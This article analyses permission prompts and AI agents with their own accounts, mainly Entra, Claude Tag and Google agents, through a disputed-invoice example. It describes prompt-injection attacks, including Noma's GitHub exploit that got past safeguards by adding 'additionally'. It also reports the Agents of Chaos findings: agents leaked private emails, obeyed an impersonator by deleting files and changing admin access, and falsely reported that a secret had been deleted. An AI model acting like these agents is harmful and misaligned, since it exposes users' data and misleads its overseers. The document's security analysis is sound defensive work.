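Here p is the chance that the action is wrong, L is the loss if it goes ahead, r is the chance that the user would notice the error if asked, and c is the cost of interrupting her. Suppose 1% of ledger corrections are wrong, a wrong one costs the firm $2,000, and Priya notices half of them. Asking her about each correction saves $10 on average and uses perhaps a dollar of her time. If opening the wrong file costs the firm $1, asking about each file saves half a cent at the same rates.

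These numbers are invented, but the formula shows an effect that people who design permission screens can miss. As the number of requests goes up, r falls, so each pointless request makes the useful ones less effective.

One way for an agent to ask less often is to rely on earlier approvals. OpenAI claims that dots are now "less likely to ask for permission you've already given", while still checking before important actions. That helps if the dot judges correctly what Priya has already permitted. Her approval of Monday's reply to the supplier may not cover Tuesday's, and Tom's Guide suggests telling the dot that it doesn't. An agent that interprets old approvals broadly asks less often, but it also turns them into standing permission without telling anyone.

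NIST points to approved "flight plans", in which the user accepts a description of the whole job before the agent starts. MiniScope's plans work similarly. A plan can replace the 41 requests to read things, but it's a poor substitute for seeing the final amount of the invoice correction, which nobody would know yet when Priya approved the plan.

The reasoning behind the reply is stronger than the evidence for it. The misuse reports in Rashidi's survey support the diagnosis, since some people will choose unrestricted access over constant requests, but they don't show that people catch more bad actions when they see fewer requests. OpenAI's claim doesn't show this either, because it is only about how often dots ask. A person is unlikely to read 43 requests as carefully as two, so the reply is probably right, but it is unclear how much asking less often helps.

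### One night's work on the invoice

Suppose Priya's agent is allowed to read her mail, open the folder with the 40 papers, and propose changes to the ledger. The supplier's email arrives at 2 a.m.

| Step | Consent it needs |
|---|---|
| Read the supplier's email | Standing permission |
| Open the 40 files | Standing permission, for that folder only |
| Compare the papers, draft a reply and a correction | None beyond that |
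| **Send the reply** | **Approval** |
| **Correct the ledger entry** | **Approval** |
| Change the supplier's bank details or pay anyone | Blocked, so Priya does it herself |

When she starts work, two requests from her agent are waiting. If she wanted it to ask about only one, it should be the reply, because nobody can reliably take back an email. An accountant can reverse the correction as long as the ledger keeps the old entry.

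The content of the requests matters as much as their number. To judge a reply to a supplier, she needs the full text, the recipient's actual address and the list of attachments, not just "Send reply to supplier?" For a change to the ledger, she needs the old amount next to the new one. The harness should take these details from the action it is about to carry out, not from the agent's own summary, because an agent that has followed a hidden instruction might describe an email with three contracts attached as a short note about an invoice.

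Even with a good request, Priya can't tell that the supplier is lying. If the supplier falsely claims by email that ten boxes never arrived and the agent accepts this, the reply and the correction will match, but both will be wrong. Priya would have to check the delivery note, so the request should link to it.

The two approvals also don't cover data that leaves without anyone sending a message, as it did through an image address in EchoLeak. The agent has standing permission to read the whole mailbox, and the user would see no approval request when its software loaded the image.

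## Agents with accounts of their own

Priya's overnight agent can open her files because it uses her access. If the firm gives the agent its own account instead, it can read Priya's mail only if she forwards it a message or someone gives that account access to her mailbox. The agent can keep working when she is on leave or has left the firm, because it doesn't depend on her login.

In this mode, the agent's own account holds the permission, even when the data belongs to someone else. If Priya shares a folder with the agent's account, the agent reads her files with its own permission, and the file store logs the agent's name. If she shared her whole mailbox, as many mail systems allow, the agent's reach would be much closer to hers, but it would still be using its own account.

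Firms gave programs their own accounts long before they had AI agents. For example, a nightly backup program usually runs under a *service account*, which belongs to a program instead of a person.

### Application identities, bot accounts and digital coworkers

Some agents' accounts come with almost everything a new employee gets, and others with little more than an identifier:

| Account | Where it works | What comes with it | Example |
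|---|---|---|---|
| Application identity | Systems that trust the directory or platform that issued it | An identifier and a way to obtain tokens, but no mailbox | An agent identity in Microsoft Entra |
| Bot account | One service | A name and permissions within that service | The Claude GitHub App |
| User-like account | Systems built for employees | A mailbox, a calendar, file storage and a directory entry | Google's coworker agents |

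An application identity is enough for an agent that works in the background, because nobody needs to email it. Microsoft's examples are agents that monitor network logs or add computing capacity when demand rises. Google's platform for building agents also issues such identities, which rely on cryptography, according to TechTarget's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform adds 'connective tissue' to Vertex AI*.

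A bot account exists inside a single service. Anthropic's *How agent identity works* describes one on GitHub. When Claude Tag, Anthropic's Slack assistant, proposes a change to a firm's code, GitHub shows the Claude GitHub App as the author. The app has no account in the firm's mail system or ledger, so an agent that works in several services needs an account in each.

A user-like account lets an agent use systems that accept only users, such as Microsoft's Exchange for mail and Teams for chat and meetings. Microsoft gives the example of an AI sales representative with a mailbox, an entry in the company address list and a human manager in the organization chart.

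An agent's account can gain more access by accident if it closely resembles an employee's. According to Microsoft, an agent's user account can join ordinary groups, including dynamic groups, which add members by rule. A rule that adds everyone in the finance department might also add the finance agent and give it access to every folder the group can open. Microsoft recommends creating such an account only when the agent has to act as a user or needs something that only users can access.

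### How Microsoft Entra identifies an agent

Many firms use Microsoft Entra ID to keep their directory of accounts and check logins. Its system for agents, Entra Agent ID, spreads an agent's identity over up to three objects:

- The *blueprint* is a template for one kind of agent. It holds the credentials.
- The *agent identity* is the main account of a particular agent. It has its own permissions and its own name in the logs, but no credentials.
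- The *agent's user account* is optional. Each one belongs permanently to a single agent identity, and an agent identity can have only one.

Suppose Priya's firm sets up an invoice agent that has to read the ledger and send mail. The agent's software uses the blueprint's credential, which might be a certificate, to request a token from Entra in the agent's name. The agent presents this token to the ledger, which checks what the agent identity is allowed to do. To send mail, the agent uses the token to get another one for its user account. The mail system accepts the second token because it identifies the holder as a user.

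The user account has no password, so nobody can guess it, steal it with a fake login page or use it to sign in as the agent. An administrator can't give the account a privileged administrator role.

Blueprints are most useful when a firm has many similar agents. Microsoft describes a company with a "Sales Assistant Agent" for each of five sales teams, such as North America and startups. All five agents come from one blueprint, so if someone finds a flaw in them, an administrator can disable all of them or withdraw a permission from them in a single step.

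However, anyone who steals the blueprint's credential could obtain tokens for all five agents. Microsoft's deployment guidance requires separate blueprints for agents that run on different platforms or under different teams, so that a break-in at one doesn't expose the others.

Entra also divides responsibility for an agent between people:

- An *owner* looks after the technical side, such as the agent's configuration.
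- A *sponsor* answers for the agent to the business and decides whether it should continue to exist, but can't change its technical settings. The sponsor can be a person or a group.
- A *manager* is the person the agent's user account reports to, as a new employee would.

In Priya's firm, the agent's owner might be an engineer and its sponsor might be the head of accounts. If the agent starts sending suppliers strange emails, the security team can look up the sponsor and call them. The engineer may know how to stop the agent but not whether the firm can manage without it until Monday.

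### Why Microsoft advises against ordinary accounts

A firm could save itself this trouble by giving the agent a normal employee account with a made-up name. Microsoft advises against it because the security tools around those accounts assume that a person is signing in:

- Conditional Access, which decides whether to allow a login, relies on rules written for people. A rule might demand a code from the user's phone, for example, and the agent has no phone.
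- ID Protection, which looks for suspicious logins, becomes less accurate. An agent that opens files at 3 a.m. may be behaving normally, whereas Priya's account doing the same would be worth investigating.
- Identity governance, the process of reviewing who still needs access, can wrongly remove the agent's permissions. This could presumably happen if a review asks each user to confirm that they still need access and the agent doesn't answer.

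Microsoft also advises against using the classic *service principal*, the identity Entra has long given to applications, for agents. Microsoft designed service principals for programs that do the same thing each time. A service principal doesn't need a sponsor, its log entries don't mark the actor as an agent, and no blueprint controls service principals as a group.

The case against using employee accounts for agents is stronger than the case against using service principals. A service principal already gives an agent its own permissions and its own name in the logs, and an Entra agent identity is technically a special kind of service principal. The main things an ordinary service principal lacks are the administrative features Microsoft built into agent identities. A firm with one agent could make up for some of these by recording who is responsible for it, but with two hundred agents that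 record would probably be out of date within weeks.

The newer version doesn't guarantee good record-keeping either. Microsoft criticizes service principals for having no "enforced sponsorship", but on its page about agent identities it says only that they "can" have a sponsor. A firm should check that each of its agents has a sponsor who still works there.

### A request to Claude Tag in a Slack channel

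Claude Tag is an assistant that people use by mentioning @Claude in Slack, a workplace chat service. Anthropic labels it a public beta and warns that its features may change. In group channels, it works through its own accounts, using a Slack app, a GitHub app, and a service account for anything else the firm connects.

Suppose Priya's firm has a channel for supplier disputes, and an administrator has connected the file store and the ledger to it. Priya pastes the supplier's email into the channel and asks Claude which total is right.

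1. Her message starts a session tied to that thread. Anyone in the channel can continue the session by replying.
2. Anthropic's servers start a sandbox for the thread, in which Claude can run code and write documents. The sandbox contains none of the credentials that the administrator set up.
3. Claude needs the invoice, so the sandbox sends a request to the file store. The request first goes to Agent Proxy, the software that stands between the sandbox and other systems.
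4. Agent Proxy checks the destination against the administrator's rules. It finds a rule for the file store, fetches the matching credential and attaches it to the request.
5. The file store sees a request from the agent's service account. It checks that account's permissions, logs the account's name and returns the invoice.
6. Claude gets the order and the delivery note in the same way, then posts its answer in the thread as the Claude app.

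As with a password broker, a hidden instruction in the supplier's email can't make Claude reveal the credential but could still make Claude use it. The proxy attaches the credential to any request that matches the rule. Claude could then delete a file only if the file store lets the service account delete it.

The proxy also forwards a request without a credential if an administrator has put the destination on a list of allowed domains or if the sandbox's network setting permits it. It blocks all other requests. The default setting permits a published set of package registries and developer sites, where programs download code. A firm that wants Claude to contact only the file store and the ledger therefore has to choose a stricter setting.

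Web search runs on Anthropic's own servers, so the proxy's rules don't apply to it, and Claude can quote a page it found by searching even when it can't open the link. The proxy also carries only web traffic (HTTP and HTTPS). If the firm's ledger were a database that uses only its own protocol, Claude couldn't reach it, whatever permissions its account had.

Administrators grant access through *access bundles*, Anthropic's term for named sets of connections and rules. They attach a bundle to the whole organization, one Slack workspace or one channel. (Anthropic calls these levels "scopes", but they are unrelated to OAuth scopes.) The same question can therefore get a fuller answer in the disputes channel than in a general one. Within a channel, Claude has the same access no matter who asks, even if that person has fewer rights than Claude does.

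People in a channel can also ask Claude to repeat a task on a schedule, such as checking for unpaid invoices each morning. These routines use the channel's connections rather than those of the person who set them up. If Priya left the firm, a routine she had created would presumably continue until someone disabled it, whereas one that used her own access would normally fail once the firm closed her accounts.

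Claude's memory can spread information from files to channels that aren't connected to them. Claude keeps notes from a private channel within that channel, but shares notes from public channels across the whole workspace. If the disputes channel is public and Claude notes that a supplier is short of cash, the note could appear in a channel with no connection to the file store.

### The same assistant in a direct message

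Priya can also message Claude privately. A direct message has no channel for an administrator to attach access to, so Anthropic runs it on her own Claude account, with the connectors she has set up.

| | In a channel | In a direct message |
|---|---|---|
| What Claude can access | What an administrator connected | What the user connected |
| Name in other systems' logs | The agent's service account | The user |
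| Author of a code change on GitHub | The Claude GitHub App | The user |
| Who pays | The organization | The user's seat |

If Priya has connected her mail and granted a scope for reading all her files, Claude can read her mailbox and all 12,000 files when she messages it privately. In the channel, Claude uses the agent's account, which can open 3,000 files but not her mailbox. Both answers appear in Slack under Claude's name, so she has little indication that the file store logs her name for the private chat and the agent's for the channel.

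The mode therefore depends on the deployment, not the product. A firm that approves "Claude in Slack" hasn't settled whose access the assistant will use. An earlier version of the Claude app in Slack always worked through each user's own account. Claude Code in Slack, a programming assistant, also works this way. People call on it by mentioning @Claude too, and it can look identical to Claude Tag. Anthropic suggests telling them apart by checking whose name is on the code changes.

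Anthropic recommends channels for shared work, and direct messages for personal tasks or for data that someone would rather access through their own account. An administrator who wants Claude to use only its own accounts can turn off direct messages.

Even in a channel, the account Claude uses depends on which credential the administrator saves. If she saves a key from her own ledger account instead of creating a service account, Claude will have her permissions and the ledger will log its actions under her name. Colleagues in Slack will still see an agent that appears to have its own identity.

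### Google's coworker agents and OpenAI's dots

On October 8, 2026, Google announced a general-purpose work agent called Gemini. In *Gemini at Work 2026*, Google Cloud's chief executive, Kurian (2026), presents it as a single agent for answering questions, doing office work and writing code. It can be a personal assistant or work for a group or role, "like an analyst in your finance department" (Kurian, quoted in CBS News, *Google launches Gemini AI workplace agent that can write code*, 2026).

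The group version of Google's agent can have its own account in Google Workspace, Google's set of office services. The account includes an email address, a calendar, file storage and an entry in the company address book. Wprost's *Gemini pracuje jak kolega z zespołu. Google pokazuje agenta AI dla firm*, a Polish report, says that colleagues can mention the agent in conversations and that the system records its actions under its own name. TecnoAndroid's *Gemini Agent, il collega IA di Google che lavora a pc spento* (2026) adds that the agent's name appears in a document's version history, so people can tell its edits from their colleagues'.

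According to TecnoAndroid, the agent can access only files that people have shared with it, and a firm can list documents that no agent may open. This list matters because in Workspace, employees can normally share their own files with a colleague without asking anyone, and an agent with an address can presumably receive files in the same way. With Claude Tag, by contrast, an administrator decides which systems to connect.

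StartupCafe's *Google Cloud lansează un agent Gemini AI pentru muncă* (2026) reports that the agent can also connect to outside systems such as Slack, Jira and Salesforce. Someone has to connect each system with a credential, so the agent's Workspace account doesn't by itself determine what it may do there. If the credential belongs to an employee, the agent uses its own access in Workspace and the employee's access in the outside system during the same task.

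For large jobs, Gemini creates temporary sub-agents, "each with their own identity", according to CBS News. Microsoft's Entra offers something similar. Software creates an identity for one interaction and deletes it afterwards, which Microsoft says gives an attacker who takes it over only a short time to use it. But creating these identities adds an unpredictable delay. It also fills the logs with the names of deleted identities, so the firm needs a record of which agent created each one.

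If a company gives one of OpenAI's specialist dots its own login to a system such as the ledger, the dot acts from its own account. An ordinary dot uses its owner's access, and will still do so after it gets the email address OpenAI has promised.

| Agent | What it has of its own | Release status |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Tag in channels | Service accounts and a GitHub App | Public beta |
| Google's coworker agents | A Workspace account with a mailbox | Private preview for selected business customers in October 2026 |
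| OpenAI's specialist dots | Credentials issued by a company | Available to companies |
| Consumer dots | An email address, once OpenAI adds it | Dots launched in September 2026; OpenAI promised the address in December |

Reports differ on Google's plans for a consumer release. Wprost says that Gemini will soon be available on some business plans and later to ordinary users, but Sood (2026), in *Google just gave Gemini a new role to fill at work*, found no word of one. TechRadar's *Google reveals Gemini Agents* says that Google intends the agent as a personal assistant as well as a work tool, which makes an eventual consumer version plausible.

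### What an administrator has to set up

Connecting an app to Priya's account takes her a minute. Giving an agent its own accounts takes longer, because someone has to make several decisions that her existing permissions would otherwise have settled. For an agent that handles disputed invoices, they might look like this:

| Decision | Possible choice |
|---|---|
| Accounts | One in the file store and one in the ledger, with a mailbox only if the agent must write to suppliers |
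| Access in each system | Read the purchasing and delivery folders; correct ledger entries, but not suppliers' bank details |
| Allowed hosts | The file store and the ledger, plus the mail server if the agent has a mailbox |
| Accountable person | The head of accounts, with an engineer for technical problems |
| End date | The end of the financial year, unless the head of accounts renews it |

The firm also has to decide how many agents should share an account. Microsoft recommends separating them by role. In its example, a retailer gives separate identities and permissions to its agents for store inventory, product comparison and supplier inventory. Ten copies of the same agent running at once during a busy period can share one identity, because separate ones would add work without making anyone more accountable. Microsoft also advises against creating an identity for every meeting or document,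 since a directory can't practically handle so many.

Administrators will find it harder to decide how much access to give an agent than how many accounts to set up. People will complain when an agent fails at its tasks because it has too little access, but not when it has too much, so its permissions are more likely to grow than to shrink.

Firms can easily forget to set an end date for an agent's accounts. When an employee leaves, the personnel department usually knows and can have the accounts closed, but a project can end without anyone thinking about the accounts its agents used. An administrator can delete an agent's user account in Entra, but someone first has to notice that it is no longer needed. An end date set at the start would make the sponsor decide whether to keep the agent. Google's spending limit, which pauses an agent until someone restarts it, can prompt a similar decision,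 but it won't pause a forgotten agent that costs almost nothing.

### The disputed invoice from the agent's account

The supplier's email arrives in Priya's inbox, where the agent can't see it. If the agent has an email address, Priya can forward the message, which gives the agent the email, its attachments and any earlier messages quoted below it, but nothing else from her mailbox. If the agent has no address, Priya can paste the email into a channel, as she did with Claude Tag.

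The agent's account can open 3,000 files. If these include all 40 papers on the dispute, the agent can open 74 unneeded files for every one it needs, compared with 299 when it has all of Priya's access. That is better, but still much broader than the folder scope, which gave the assistant only those 40 papers.

Suppose three of the delivery notes are in a warehouse folder that nobody has shared with the agent. It finds 37 papers and may not detect that any are missing, because file stores generally omit files an account can't open from its search results. Priya notices and shares the three notes, so the agent can now open 3,003 files. It keeps that access after the dispute ends unless someone remembers to remove it. If thirty employees had each shared a hundred different files in this way, the agent would have gained access to its original 3,000 without anybody deciding that it should have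 so many.

The agent's reply goes out from its own address. The supplier has never heard from this address and might suspect fraud, since scammers often write about invoices from unfamiliar addresses. The supplier's answer will also go to the agent's mailbox, so Priya won't see it unless the agent copies her in. The firm could stop strangers from writing to the agent by setting the mailbox to reject outside mail, but then the supplier's answer would bounce. It may be simpler for the agent to draft the reply and for Priya to send it, so that the agent doesn't need permission to send mail.

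When the agent corrects the ledger, the log lists the agent's account. This is more accurate than listing Priya, who didn't make the change, but the log doesn't show that she asked for it. An auditor would have to find the email she forwarded or the Slack thread. On GitHub, each code change Claude Tag proposes links back to the thread it came from. The firm could similarly have the agent link to Priya's request in the ledger entry's comment field.

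## Does an account of its own make an agent safer?

More accurate logs are one reason to give an agent its own account. The full argument has four premises:

1. When an agent has its own name in the logs, people can tell what it did.
2. When it has its own permissions, it can do only limited damage if it makes a mistake or an attacker misleads it.
3. When it has one account, the firm can cut it off by disabling that account.
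4. When it works for a group, it can't sensibly borrow the access of any one member.

Logs, permissions and a single off switch all help, but only if someone sets them up carefully and keeps them up to date. Even then, an agent shared by a group can give people access that the firm has refused them.

### Who asked for the change

Suppose thirty people share the invoice agent in a Slack channel. While correcting the ledger, it wrongly cuts $4,000 from an invoice. Because the agent has its own account, the log shows that it made the change, so the accountant doesn't have to ask all thirty people whether they entered it by mistake.

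But the accountant also has to find out who asked for the correction and what they said, because the mistake may have been in the request. According to Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (2026), Claude Tag records every scheduled routine, saved memory and network call that uses the agent's credentials. The accountant could usually find the request by comparing this record with the Slack thread. This is harder if three people in the thread disagreed about the total, or if a routine that someone set up in spring made the correction at 6 a.m.

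The firm could avoid this detective work by having the software around the model save the requester's name with each change. It should also save the permanent user ID, because many chat services let people change their display names. The model shouldn't supply this information, since it might take a name from the conversation, where anyone can type one.

### Private files in a public comment

An attacker who misleads the agent can steal at most 3,000 files if it uses its own account, compared with 12,000 if it uses Priya's. The agent's account also has no access to her mailbox or the payment portal. But this protection depends on what access the firm grants the account, and an administrator can undo much of it with one overly broad setting.

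A demonstration on GitHub in July 2026 showed how. GitHub Agentic Workflows, launched earlier that year, lets a team write instructions for an AI agent that runs when something happens in a repository, a project's store of code. The agent can, for example, respond to issues, which are bug reports and requests posted on the project's page. On a public repository, strangers can post issues too.

InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) describes the workflow that the security firm Noma tested. The workflow started when someone assigned an issue. It then read the issue's title and text and posted a comment in reply. It had permission to read the organization's other repositories, including private ones.

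Noma's researchers posted an issue that looked like a request from a sales executive. It included a question about the README file (a project's introductory page) in a private repository. The agent fetched the file and published its contents in a comment that anyone could read. GitHub had safeguards against this. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* reports that the researchers tried several variations before they got past the safeguards by adding the word "additionally". An attacker would have needed no programming skill and no access to the organization.

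The workflow met all three parts of Willison's condition for data theft, since it could read private code, took in text from strangers and could post in public.

Reports differ on who was at fault. SecurityWeek calls the problem a critical vulnerability in GitHub's product, while Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) blames the workflow's configuration. The settings described in GitHub's *Cross-Repository Operations* give some support to both views. By default, the agent's GitHub tools can read only the current repository and public ones, so someone has to deliberately add another credential before the agent can read other private repositories. Once they do, the agent can read every repository the credential covers, unless they also set a limit.

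Four months earlier, GitHub had already noted in *Under the hood* (2026) that a misled agent could put stolen secrets in issues and comments. It described isolating the agent and restricting its internet access, but a firewall can't stop the agent from leaking secrets in a comment it is supposed to post.

The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports that Noma believes no code change can fix the flaw. Noma proposed a warning in GitHub's documentation about sharing keys between repositories, which GitHub had not added when the article appeared. Noma compares prompt injection to SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. A reader quoted by InfoQ points out that developers fixed SQL injection by keeping data separate from commands, but people who write to an agent often want it to treat their text as an instruction. An agent that ignored every request in an issue would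 be useless for handling issues.

Microsoft (2026) found that attackers are already trying this in public GitHub repositories, including by putting instructions in a part of an issue that a browser doesn't display but a model reads. It advises security teams to treat a workflow as high-risk if it reads untrusted content and has access to secrets, file-reading tools or a way to communicate with the outside.

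That description would fit Priya's invoice agent if it read suppliers' emails, had access to 3,000 files and replied from its own mailbox. The firm could split the work between two agents. One would write to suppliers and could open only the 40 papers on the dispute. The other would keep access to all 3,000 files but take requests only from staff and have no way to send anything outside the firm. A supplier's hidden instruction could then expose the 40 papers but not the rest, provided nobody let the agents pass messages to each other. The internal agent might still read a malicious instruction in a stored file, which is why it must be unable to send anything outside.

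### Switching off an agent that everyone has forgotten

If thirty employees each connect an assistant to three systems, the firm has ninety grants to revoke when it finds a problem. Anthropic argues that giving Claude its own identity avoids this, because revoking that identity ends Claude's access everywhere the identity was used. This would make it easier for an administrator to stop an agent that is behaving strangely.

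Someone still has to know that the agent exists. ITPro's *AI agents are gaining employee-level access. How partners can stop over-privileged automation*, by an executive at the identity-management company JumpCloud, explains how firms lose track of their agents. A team trying out an agent gives it an existing service account or key. The trial goes well, people come to depend on the agent, and it gets new tasks and broader permissions. The original credential stays active, but nobody is quite sure who is responsible for it.

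JumpCloud surveyed 800 IT leaders in Britain and the United States. In 83% of their organizations, accounts and other identities for software outnumbered employees, and only 21% had controls to manage them. JumpCloud sells such controls. The figures cover more than AI agents, but they still suggest that many firms would struggle to list the accounts they might have to disable.

The survey also found that a quarter of organizations required human review before high-risk AI actions, down from 40% six months earlier. An agent that never asks for approval is easier to forget, because there are no regular requests to remind people that it's running.

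An agent with its own account doesn't stop when the person who set it up leaves the firm, so an end date is especially important.

GitHub recommends using a GitHub App, an identity for software, instead of a personal access token, because GitHub can revoke the app's tokens automatically. These tokens are short-lived, so a thief who copies one has less time to use it. But a forgotten agent can keep requesting new tokens as long as the app stays installed.

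### Whose access should a group's agent use?

Anthropic gives two reasons for not running Claude Tag on one person's access in a shared channel. One is that agents now work alone for longer. Anthropic says the length of the tasks agents can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months. Agents also now schedule work for later and respond to events after the person who asked has logged off.

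Several people may also direct the agent together. Anthropic gives the example of a channel where three engineers and a product manager are fixing a fault, and asks whose permissions should apply. If Claude used the access of whoever wrote last, it might be able to open a file for one message but not the next. If it used one person's access throughout, the others could ask it to look through that person's files.

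This problem would remain even if Claude answered only the person whose access it uses, because everyone in the channel can read the answer. Suppose Priya asks what the firm spends on staff for a client, and Claude finds the overshared salary spreadsheet in her files. She was technically allowed to open it, but now the whole channel can see the figures. Anthropic says Claude's own accounts prevent such leaks, because without personal credentials "a shared channel can never become a side door into someone's private documents".

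"Never" is too strong, judging by *Understanding Claude Tag's access model in Slack* (2026), an analysis by the security company Tenable. Claude uses a GitHub app with a list of permitted repositories, but Tenable reports that for connectors such as Google Drive, Claude reuses the OAuth credential of the administrator or owner who made the connection. If she connected her everyday account, people in the channel may well be able to reach her documents through Claude. She can avoid this by creating a separate Drive account for Claude, sharing only the necessary files with it, and connecting that account instead.

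An agent that uses its own account is also no longer bound by the requester's limits. Anthropic says that a channel member who can't open a code repository can ask Claude to read it, if the channel's settings allow Claude to do so. It calls this "unusual" but considers it a necessary step towards agents that work on their own and for whole teams.

### The compiler that overwrote the billing records

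Security engineers have known for decades what can go wrong when a program uses its own permissions for someone else. The standard example comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*. About eleven years earlier, a company called Tymshare was selling time on shared computers. Its customers used a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run, and it destroyed the company's billing records without any fault in its code:

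1. The compiler collected statistics about its use in a file. To let it write this file, Tymshare's engineers gave it permission to write to any file in its own directory.
2. Customers could give the compiler the name of a file in which to put debugging output, which helps programmers find mistakes.
3. The billing records were in the compiler's directory too. A customer learned the name of that file and gave it as the place for the debugging output.
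4. The compiler asked the operating system to open the file. The system saw that the compiler had permission to write there and allowed it.
5. The debugging output replaced the billing records.

The customer didn't have permission to write to the billing file, but the compiler did. Hardy stresses that the code for writing the output was correct when the programmers wrote it. It became dangerous when somebody gave the compiler a new permission for an unrelated purpose.

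Hardy considers some obvious repairs and rejects them. The compiler could refuse to write to the billing file, but the directory held other sensitive files. It could refuse to put output anywhere in the directory, but some people might have a legitimate reason to want it there. Tymshare's engineers kept adding exceptions, and the last time Hardy wrote out the rule for opening a file, it needed fourteen "ands" and "ors".

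He thinks the problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and its own permission, and no way to specify which one to use for a particular file. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two. With it, the compiler could have tried to open the billing file using only the customer's authority, and the system would have refused. But some programs needed more than two kinds of authority, and the change didn't extend easily to permissions for things other than files.

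Hardy preferred *capabilities*, which are references that both identify a file and carry permission to use it. Customers would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and they couldn't give it one they didn't have.

Similarly, when Priya forwards an email to the agent or uploads a document, she can give it only what she already has. But if she asks it to look something up, she only describes what she wants, and the agent opens the file with its own permission. A firm could require people to supply sensitive documents themselves and let the agent search only the rest. This would work for one contract but be tedious for 40 papers.

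Hardy also mentions a related problem, the Trojan horse, a program that misuses the authority of whoever runs it. An assistant that uses Priya's access has this problem, because a hidden instruction can make it use her rights against her. Giving the agent its own account protects her rights, but lets other people try to exploit the agent's rights.

### The 1,000 files Priya may not open

Priya could ask the agent and learn what is in the 1,000 files that it can open and she can't. These files are A minus U, the files the agent can open minus those she can.

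Priya needn't be trying to get round the rules. Suppose she asks why the supplier's prices have gone up, and the agent finds a memo, meant only for the purchasing managers, about plans to replace the supplier next year. The agent quotes the memo because it seems relevant. Priya may not realise that she wasn't allowed to read it, and she might mention the plan when she writes to the supplier. The file store's log shows only that the agent opened a file it was allowed to open.

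The Tymshare customer had to know the name of the billing file, but Priya can reach the memo without knowing it exists, because an agent that searches by meaning can find it from an ordinary question. This makes the agent a more helpful but riskier deputy than the compiler.

The same problem affects changes. If Priya may correct only the ledger entries for her own clients, and the agent may correct any entry, she can change a colleague's figures by asking the agent to do it. To prevent that, the firm would need a rule about who may ask the agent for which corrections. The ledger can't enforce that rule because these corrections all come from the agent's account.

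Anthropic advises administrators who worry about this to limit a channel's access to what its least-privileged member may see. That works if managers can open everything their junior staff can, but in many firms junior staff can open some files that their managers can't.

Suppose the channel has just two members, Priya and a warehouse manager named Tomas. Of the agent's 3,000 files, Priya can open 2,000 and Tomas can open 1,500, and there are 900 that they can both open. The table shows how many files each of them could reach only through the agent:

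| Files the agent may open | Priya gains | Tomas gains |
|---|---|---|
| All 3,000 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| The 1,500 that Tomas can open | 600 | 0 |
| The 900 that both can open | 0 | 0 |

Tomas has the fewest permissions, but limiting the agent to his files still gives Priya access to 600 files she isn't allowed to open. The safe set is the overlap of everyone's permissions, U₁ ∩ U₂ ∩ … ∩ Uₙ for a channel with n members. It can be smaller than any one person's set, and each new member can shrink it further. If Tomas isn't allowed to see invoices, an agent limited to the overlap can't open the disputed one.

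The firm could set up a private channel for the few people who handle disputes, since Claude Tag can have different access in each private channel, while public channels in a workspace share one identity. Tenable quotes Anthropic's warning that anyone who joins a public channel gets whatever access an administrator has attached to it, so that "the channel's join policy becomes the effective access control". In most Slack workspaces anyone can join a public channel, so its least-privileged member could be a newly hired temp.

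Anthropic's other advice makes this limit harder to keep. Anthropic says the teams that benefit most give Claude generous access from the start and then cut back. Each connected system makes the others more useful, since Claude can combine a Slack thread, a document and a database query in one answer. A few lines later, Anthropic recommends starting with basic permissions in a few channels, reading the logs, and adding access one grant at a time. A firm that starts this way will probably get less from Claude at first, but it still seems the better choice for a channel with access to contracts or salaries, because an administrator can add a missing permission later but can't undo a disclosure.

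### What Tenable found

Tenable sent Anthropic a report about Claude Tag's access model on June 30, 2026, a week after the product's release. Anthropic replied within hours with a clarification, and two days later said it had passed Tenable's comments about the setup screens to the product team. Tenable compares Claude Tag to older bots that publish software or automate tasks under their own identities, and doesn't present the access model as a security flaw.

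Tenable's main concern is that Slack settings now control access to other systems. An employee who invites a colleague to a channel may see this as adding him to a conversation, but the invitation can also let him ask Claude about every repository connected to the channel. Tenable recommends requiring approval for invitations to sensitive channels and reviewing each channel's members together with the access it grants.

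Firms on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can also restrict who may give Claude instructions. Claude then treats messages from everyone else in a thread as untrusted. But people without permission can still read Claude's answers, and new members can scroll back to answers from before they joined. So the restriction does more to prevent unauthorized requests than to protect confidential information.

According to Tenable, one advantage of giving Claude its own account is that people can't use Claude to exercise their own privileges, so it makes changes only in places an administrator has chosen. For example, a senior engineer with access to everything can't have Claude alter a database from a channel where Claude is only allowed to read it.

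For tasks that don't need a shared identity, Tenable recommends using each person's own access. Slack's own GitHub integration already does this, so users see only what their GitHub accounts allow. Tenable is an Anthropic partner, which gives it a reason to avoid criticizing the company, yet its advice is stricter than Anthropic's. Anthropic plans to add an option to check the requester's permissions as well as the agent's.

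### Twenty researchers against six agents

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) give the fullest description of how agents with their own accounts behave when strangers write to them. They set up six agents with OpenClaw, each on its own virtual machine. The agents had their own email accounts and talked to people on Discord, a chat service. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner but also answered other people.

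The agents could run any command on their machines and rewrite their own instructions. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make them misbehave. The paper describes eleven cases, most of them failures by the agents, and five further attempts that didn't go as the researchers expected, mostly because the agents resisted.

Several of the failures gave outsiders access to information through an agent:

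- One researcher told an agent called Ash that he urgently needed a list of recent emails. Ash sent him 124 records with senders and subjects, most of them unrelated to him, and then the full text of nine messages.
- An agent called Jarvis refused to give out a Social Security number when someone asked for it directly. Asked for the whole email, it supplied the number along with bank details.

This is a confused deputy problem in which the requester has no access at all, so U is empty and A minus U is everything the agent can open.

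Another attack shows why logs need a permanent user ID. A researcher changed his Discord display name to that of Ash's owner. Ash noticed the impersonation in the channel where they had been talking, because his user ID hadn't changed. But when he opened a new private channel under the same false name, Ash accepted him as its owner, deleted files that held its memory and settings, and followed his instructions to change who had administrative access. In a log that recorded only display names, those instructions would have appeared to come from the owner.

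The agents' reports were unreliable too. Someone other than Ash's owner asked it to delete an email that contained a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it wiped its local mail setup and reported that the secret was gone. The email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website, and the owner couldn't use the mail program until he reinstalled it.

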